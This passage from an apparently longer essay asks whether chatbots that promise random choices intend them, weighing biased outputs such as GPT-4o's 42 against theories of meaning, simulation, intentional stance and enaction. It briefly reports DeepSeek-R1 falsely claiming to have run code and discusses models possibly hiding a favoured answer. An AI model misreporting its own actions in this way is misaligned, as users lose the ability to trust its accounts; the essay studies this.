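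One answer can still be evidence for someone who already suspects a particular bias. Suppose an asker thinks it equally likely that a speaker is fair, with a 1% chance of saying 42, and that the speaker says 42 in 78% of cases. After hearing 42, the asker should be $0.78/(0.78+0.01)$, or about 99%, confident of the bias. That confidence depends mostly on what the asker already knew about 42. If the speaker instead secretly favoured 88 and answered 88, the same asker would learn nothing about that preference.

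Collecting more answers gives a better estimate of the chances of each answer, but may not reveal how the speaker chooses. For example, a researcher could survey everyone whose minute of birth ends in 7. If birth minutes are unrelated to income, this should give a representative sample of incomes, even though the selection rule involves no chance. Changing the circumstances and seeing how the speaker responds helps show what the speaker intends.

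### Changing the requested odds

A speaker who intends to follow the requested odds should change how often they give each answer when those odds change. Suppose someone asks for A with a probability of 30%, then 40%, 60% and 70%, and collects many separate answers to each request. A speaker who followed the odds perfectly would match all four percentages. One who tried but leaned towards an even split might give A 38, 44, 56 and 62% of the time. One who always gave the more likely option would give A 0, 0, 100 and 100% of the time.

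A gradual change is much better evidence of an attempt to follow the odds than a single reversal, such as GPT-4o's switch from A to B when Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages.

A gradual change would make it unlikely that the promise was just a stock phrase attached to a fixed habit. It wouldn't prove intention, because a thermostat also responds to its setting, and few people would say it intends to warm the room. A person may sincerely want to answer A 60% of the time without knowing how to make that differ from 70%, so the absence of a change wouldn't rule out intention either.

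### Showing the speaker its record

Suppose the teacher looks back over 30 lessons and finds that one pupil, Ana, presented first in 12 of them. If every pupil had an equal chance, she would have presented first about three times, and she would reach 12 or more in only about one in 65,000 sets of 30 lessons. Anscombe's contrast between intention and belief suggests two ways to respond. If "I choose randomly" was only a description, the teacher misjudged how they choose and should correct the description. If it expressed an intention, the teacher failed to carry it out and should change how they select pupils.

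The right correction depends on what the teacher intended. To give equal chances, the teacher should still name Ana with a probability of 10% next time, because earlier lessons don't affect a fair draw. Leaving her out until the others catch up would give equal turns instead. Similarly, a speaker who stops saying 42 after seeing its record still isn't choosing randomly from 1 to 100, because a fair draw gives 42 one time in a hundred.

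If a speaker shown a record of its past answers corrects its later ones by the right amount, that would be evidence that it treats fairness as a standard for its own answers. The speaker could also be trying to please, since people rarely show someone such a record unless they want a change. To check, the asker could present a similar record as somebody else's. If the speaker changes just as much, it is probably reacting to the implied request. GPT-4o's error on the 70/30 choice was no smaller when the prompt reported its past frequencies, but a speaker that doesn't improve may still intend to choose randomly and lack a method that works.

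### Reaching for a coin or code

Bratman's account predicts that a speaker who wants equal chances but doubts it can produce them unaided will look for other means. *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* (Shao, 2025) describes using a coin as delegating the final selection to a random device. On the usual view, which Shao disputes, this is only one of many equally good ways to choose arbitrarily. If that view is right, a speaker who means only "arbitrarily" doesn't need a coin, and one who bothers to use one probably wants something more. But Shao argues that delegating the decision also has a psychological benefit, so a person may flip a coin for that benefit rather than for fairness.

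A speaker may behave the same way out of habit, having learned to answer every request containing the word "random" with a few lines of code. The asker can test for this by changing the situation but not the aim. A speaker who uses the coin to get equal chances should refuse one that is known to be weighted, or correct for the weighting, and should look for a substitute if the code fails to run. If the asker says that any number will do, the speaker has no reason to use the coin or the code.

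Failing to use a randomizing device is weaker evidence, because the speaker may think its unaided choice is fair enough or may not know that a device is available.

The speaker also has to accept the result. If someone flips a fair coin and flips once more whenever they dislike the first result, the side they prefer has a 75% chance (1/2 + 1/4) of being the final result.

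## Who, if anyone, intends to choose randomly

When a teacher says "I'll choose randomly", the same person makes the promise, picks the name and can look back on earlier lessons. When a chatbot says it, the speaker is less obvious. The network scores the candidate words, separate code draws one, the "I" refers to the Assistant, and other copies may be answering the same request in thousands of other conversations. Philosophers and AI researchers have four main accounts of who is speaking, which differ on whether anyone could mean the sentence.

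### Likely words and a willing listener

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. They distinguish this from conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses. "I'll choose randomly" therefore has its conventional English meaning whatever produces it. A listener then has to guess what the speaker intends, and they argue that a language model has no intent to guess.

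In their best-known illustration, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in one islander's place. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", because such replies used to follow similar messages. She finds the reply meaningful only because she supplies all of its meaning herself. If she asked for a random number, the octopus could send "I'll choose randomly: 7" because such replies used to follow similar requests.

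Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that users who ask a model a question are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the distribution of words in human text, whatever they think they are asking. After preference training, the question becomes which likely words users and raters would approve of. In Shanahan's example, the original model might equally well praise or insult a politician, while the tuned model calls him "a well-known politician". Preference training could similarly replace many possible numbers with one acceptable answer.

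If the promise to choose randomly and the number that follows are both just likely text, a model can easily describe a random choice correctly and make it badly, as GPT-4o does. This account also fits DeepSeek-R1's false statements that it had run code. The size of the change after tuning is harder to reconcile with it. Shanahan describes the tuned distribution as "slightly skewed", but tuning took Gemma-3-4B from fairly even choices to almost always answering 17. One can still call 17 "likely", since whatever a model usually writes is likely by definition, but then the account would have fitted a fair choice equally well.

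Bender and Koller argue more definitely that a system trained only on the form of language can't connect its words to anything outside language. A request for a random number is an unusual case for this argument because it concerns the speaker's own messages. The octopus in their thought experiment can't build a catapult, but it could send every number equally often. Current chatbots also learn from more than text. Arabi and colleagues rewarded a model for answers that were too rare among 64 replies, which tied the wording of a request to how often the model gave each answer. Bender and Koller could accept this result, since such training supplies more than form, and still deny that matching a frequency means intending it.

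A model's statement that it chose randomly can be false even if nobody intends anything, just as a stopped clock can show the wrong time. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses whether generated text is meaningful, and notes that on externalist theories of meaning the answer depends partly on factors outside the model that produced it.

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) explains that Shanahan's earlier paper was about when to use certain words, not about what exists. Shanahan finds talk of belief increasingly appropriate as a system becomes able to see, run code and act in the world, because people ordinarily use the word for creatures that change what they do after finding something out. By a similar standard, "I'll choose randomly" suits a chatbot that runs a random number function better than one that writes 42 straight away.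 A model that checked its own draws without being told to, found them uneven and switched to another method would give Shanahan more reason to speak of intention.

### A character and whatever plays it

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compares a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does, but when the student fails an exam, nobody says that the laws of physics failed it. Similarly, characters in generated text can have goals that the network doesn't have, and the network will just as readily continue a story in which they fail. Shanahan and colleagues adopt this distinction, arguing that the simulator has no beliefs or goals but can play a character who appears to have them.

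On this account, the Assistant's "I'll choose randomly" is like a line in a play. A character can sincerely announce a fair roll of a die, and the roll is fair in the story, even though the script fixes it as a six. The Assistant's promise likewise holds within the role even though the number comes from outside it. This doesn't help anyone who relies on the number, and Shanahan and colleagues stress that role-played actions can have real consequences. The attacker in the server patrol test would benefit from the skew even if the choice were random in the story.

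If the network simulates whatever the text depicts, its numbers should show human habits when the text depicts a person naming a number, but not when it depicts a fair die. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus tested this on OpenAI's base model davinci and its tuned successor text-davinci-002. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci gave fairly even probabilities, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When other prompts stated that the number came from a fair die and that the answerer was only reporting it, the tuned model's numbers were still skewed, but towards the highest number. To janus, the model seemed to be simulating a weighted die or a dishonest reporter.

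The tuned model did produce a fairly flat distribution when the prompt made it act as a Python interpreter. It was then more even than davinci, though the trick worked much less well when the code appeared inside a chat. The interpreter result is what the role-play account would lead one to expect, but the die result is not. Its defenders can reply that it was meant for base models. Shanahan and colleagues say that the line between simulator and character may start to break down after reinforcement learning. According to janus, text-davinci-002 behaved more like a goal-directed agent than a simulator. (janus had first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, then learned that OpenAI had apparently trained this model by another method.)

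The account also suggests that a base model's even answers may not come from a random choice by anyone. Shanahan and colleagues describe such a model as keeping many possible characters open at once. If $X$ is the number and $S$ is the character who gives it, the entropy of the answers splits into two parts:

$$H(X) = H(X \mid S) + I(X;S)$$

The entropy of a model's answers combines how unpredictable each character is on average with how much the answers differ between characters. If each character always gave the same answer but different characters had different favourites, the first part would be zero. The model's answers could still be perfectly even, although no character had chosen randomly. Tuning that settles on one character would remove the second part. Researchers could test how much the second part matters by giving a base model longer and longer descriptions of one speaker before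 the request. If the entropy fell steadily, much of the original evenness probably came from uncertainty about who was speaking.

Shanahan and colleagues also propose a way to tell a character's honest mistakes from its lies. When the user regenerates the reply, a claim the model has made up will change, while a mistake stored in the weights stays the same. A lie may stay the same too, but a good liar adapts it to what each listener knows. Regenerating doesn't help with random numbers, because the repetition is itself the fault, so comparing listeners is more useful. A character hiding a favourite should spread its answers more evenly for a user who has kept a record of them. When the prompt reported GPT-4o's past frequencies, its fair coin improved somewhat, but it still gave the likelier option every time on the 70/30 choice, which is at most weak evidence of hiding.

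### The description that predicts best

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means interpreting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. On accounts in this tradition, a speaker intends to choose randomly if describing it that way helps enough to explain and predict its behaviour. Keeling and Street (2026) use Dennett's idea of "real patterns" to argue that attributing minds to chatbot characters can be justified in this way. In the abstract of the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls the systems people talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

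Assuming that GPT-4o favours 42 predicts its next answer to a fixed prompt much better than assuming that it is trying to be random. One way to score a forecast is to give it $-\log_2 p$ bits when an answer with forecast probability $p$ comes up, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who expects GPT-4o to choose evenly from 1 to 100 scores 6.64 bits per answer. A forecaster who gives 42 a probability of 78% and divides the rest evenly among the other 99 numbers scores 2.22 bits on average.

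That advantage disappears as soon as the request changes, because "it favours 42" implies nothing about coins or letters. A third description, that the model gives whichever single reply seems best, covers more cases:

| What happened | "It tries to match the odds" | "It favours 42" | "It gives the best single reply" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls | Wrong | Right | Mostly right, but leaves the number open |
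| With 42 excluded, GPT-4o gave 37 in 52% | Wrong | No prediction | Partly right, but leaves the number open |
| GPT-4o went from always A to always B when the odds were swapped | Wrong | No prediction | Right |
| GPT-4o's two-entry lists of coin flips were half heads overall | Right | No prediction | Right |
| Larger Qwen3 models correctly converted a supplied random number | Right | No prediction | Right |

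The third description doesn't explain why GPT-4o gives other numbers in 22% of calls, but it is the best overall. It still attributes an aim to the model, though a different one from the aim in the model's promise. The reply may include the promise because it makes the reply better.

A defender of "trying" can answer that people also try to be random and fail. In janus's tests, specifying that the number should be random made both models' probabilities more even. GPT-5.4 came closer to the 70/30 target than GPT-4o did, so it is a better candidate for trying. The small model that Arabi and colleagues trained is a better candidate still, because its answers moved towards the stated odds even for unfamiliar kinds of distribution. If prediction is what counts, an hour of training may have given that model an intention it lacked, or at least a quasi-intention.

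The best description also depends on the level of analysis. Someone who could read the logits for a given prompt would not need the words "trying" or "favouring". But nobody can list the logits for every possible request in advance, so a short description that works across many requests is useful.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this standard is too easy to meet. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and dispositions to act, not just useful predictions, and argue that language models meet key conditions in several theories of representation. For a random choice, the most relevant discovery would be an internal representation of the stated odds that the network uses both to describe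 them and to draw from them. The activity pattern that Baroni and colleagues used to raise or lower entropy is a start, but it controls only how spread out the answers are. If a representation of "70%" affected the description but not the draw, that would count against an intention to follow the odds.

### An agent that plays itself

Asvin G. and Lindsey think post-training may change the relation between the network and the Assistant. A base model learns to predict text that it can't affect. Post-training usually trains only the Assistant's turns, and often selects them for success at a task or for people's approval. The network might then stop merely predicting the Assistant and start acting as the Assistant, with its internal states helping to determine what it does next. They call this a shift from simulation to "enaction".

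They suggest that an acting model would benefit from more certain token probabilities, because each uncertain draw adds noise that could divert the reply from the model's plan. Low entropy would therefore help with almost any request except one for a random choice, which has to come from the sampler.

Several of their measurements are consistent with this. In the tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy per token was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. Five tuned models all had lower entropy in the Assistant's turns than in the user's. When Llama processed its own text in different personas, entropy was lowest for the default Assistant. In OLMo-3 32B, supervised fine-tuning lowered entropy on the model's own text relative to other models' text, but only in the Assistant's turn. Preference training extended the effect to other formats.

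"I'll choose randomly" is the hardest statement to defend on this account. If the model is already committed to 42 when it writes the sentence, it resembles a teacher who promises a random choice after deciding which pupil to name. A defender could say that the model can't tell it is committed, which would make the sentence mistaken but not insincere.

Two results from other studies are hard to reconcile with enaction. The entropy advantage for a model's own text was absent at around 2 billion parameters, but the tuned Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-1.7B already gave one number almost every time. And when Jang and colleagues removed the chat format, OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning sampled just as badly as before, although under enaction the Assistant's turn should matter. A defender can reply that a number at the start of a reply comes before there is any of the model's own text to recognise, and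 that a question-and-answer prompt also calls for something like the Assistant. These replies are fair, but they leave enaction explaining little about the number except that tuned models answer with sharp probabilities.

Low entropy alone can't establish commitment, since a loaded die has low entropy too. A commitment should persist when someone interferes with it. janus changed words in the middle of text-davinci-002's answer to the question "are bugs real?" and let the model continue. It usually incorporated the change and then returned to nearly the same ending, that people must decide for themselves. This is better evidence of a goal than a high probability at each token, although things without goals can also return to the same state after a disturbance, as a marble in a bowl does.

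A similar test could use the models' ability to notice when someone else began their reply. Researchers could ask for a random number, fill in either the model's most frequent answer, such as 42, or 88, and then ask whether the number was its own. If the model accepted 42 but rejected 88, it would be treating 42 as its choice, which would support enaction. That result would also undermine the promise, because no number in the range should seem out of character for someone who chooses at random.

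### Whether the sampler belongs to the speaker

A language model's sampler is more like a coin than the hand that tosses it, because the hand is part of the person and the coin doesn't have to belong to them. The network can't control which token the sampler draws, but it sets new odds before each draw.

Shanahan's 2024 note makes it hard to leave out the sampler, because a model has no behaviour to interpret without a loop that draws tokens. Shanahan and colleagues also count sampling as part of the simulator. janus treats the draws as something people do to the model: "It's we who choose to sample tokens". Asvin G. and Lindsey treat the draws as a source of noise that a model has reason to limit when it acts.

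Whether the sampler counts as part of the speaker matters when the network gives nearly even odds and the sampler skews them. The base version of OLMo-2-7B chooses almost evenly among the numbers up to 30, but at a temperature of zero it would answer 19 every time. If the speaker includes the sampler, it has not chosen randomly, but if the speaker is only the network, the operator removed the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. In the tuned Gemma-3-4B, the bias is in the network on either view.

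To keep a promise to choose randomly, a speaker only has to leave the decision to something fair, which need not be part of the speaker. A teacher can do this by drawing from a hat. A model uses its sampler in much the same way when it writes a random string and computes its answer from that string.

People quickly adjust to changes in their own limbs, and a comparable adjustment in a model would be a reason to count the sampler as part of the speaker. For B to come up 30% of the time and A 70%, the logit of A must exceed that of B by

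$$g = T \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}$$

which is 0.42 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.85 at 1 and 1.69 at 2. A network that kept the gap at 0.85 would give B 16%, 30% and 40% of the time. Researchers could have a model make a long series of such choices in one conversation at an unusual temperature, and see whether the gap moved in the right direction.

The network has no direct access to the temperature, but the sampled tokens give some evidence of it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a base model's entropy stayed roughly flat over a text sampled at a temperature of 1, fell at low temperatures and rose at a high one. So the network reacts to the sampler, but in a way that moves its answers further from the stated odds. For example, a low temperature already sharpens the distribution, and the network sharpens it further. If a tuned model corrected for the temperature instead, that would be much better evidence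 that the network and sampler work as one agent.

### One conversation or all of them

GPT-4o's preference for 42 becomes visible only across many separate conversations. In his abstract, Chalmers describes what a user talks to as a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but is still a single cart that the customer can rely on. But Jonathan Birch, whose view Keeling and Street discuss, argues that if several models may contribute to one conversation, there is no continuous mind that the character could be.

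A speaker that lasts for one conversation can be biased even though it promises equal chances and answers only once, because the bias is in the probabilities behind that answer. Further conversations only reveal the bias, as further tosses reveal that a coin is loaded. The speaker can therefore break its promise without ever being able to find out.

If the speaker is the model across all its conversations, "I'll choose randomly" is closer to a casino's assurance that its wheel is fair. The claim is then about how often the model gives each answer, which training can correct. Arabi and colleagues could reward rare answers only because they compared 64 replies, which would be impossible within a single conversation. But the conversations aren't connected while they are running. Giving each one a record of the others might not help either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it saw its earlier digits,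 balanced them by avoiding recent ones.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that there is a stable agent at either level. They argue that a single prompt and reply provide too little information to distinguish an agent from the network or the prompt. They look for persistence across conversations, and see a problem when the same prompt produces different outputs. A promise to choose randomly is an exception, because keeping it requires the outputs to vary while their distribution stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always answered 47, so it looks very persistent by Perrier and Bennett's standard, but it kept the promise very badly.

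The choice of speaker also matters when prompts vary, as in the participation test with random identifiers. GPT-6 Sol stayed close to the target across all conversations, but the identifier largely determined its answer in each one.

Shanahan and colleagues also allow that the character's idea of who it is may be part of the role and change with the conversation. They quote a reply in which ChatGPT explained that "I" sometimes meant the particular instance and sometimes ChatGPT as a whole. Researchers could vary this by telling a model in some prompts that "you" means this conversation and in others that it means every copy now answering the same request. A model that accepted the second reading would have a reason to look for something that differs between copies, such as a fresh random string. If the instruction changed neither the model's method nor the spread of its answers, then which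 "I" was speaking would not affect the number it gave.
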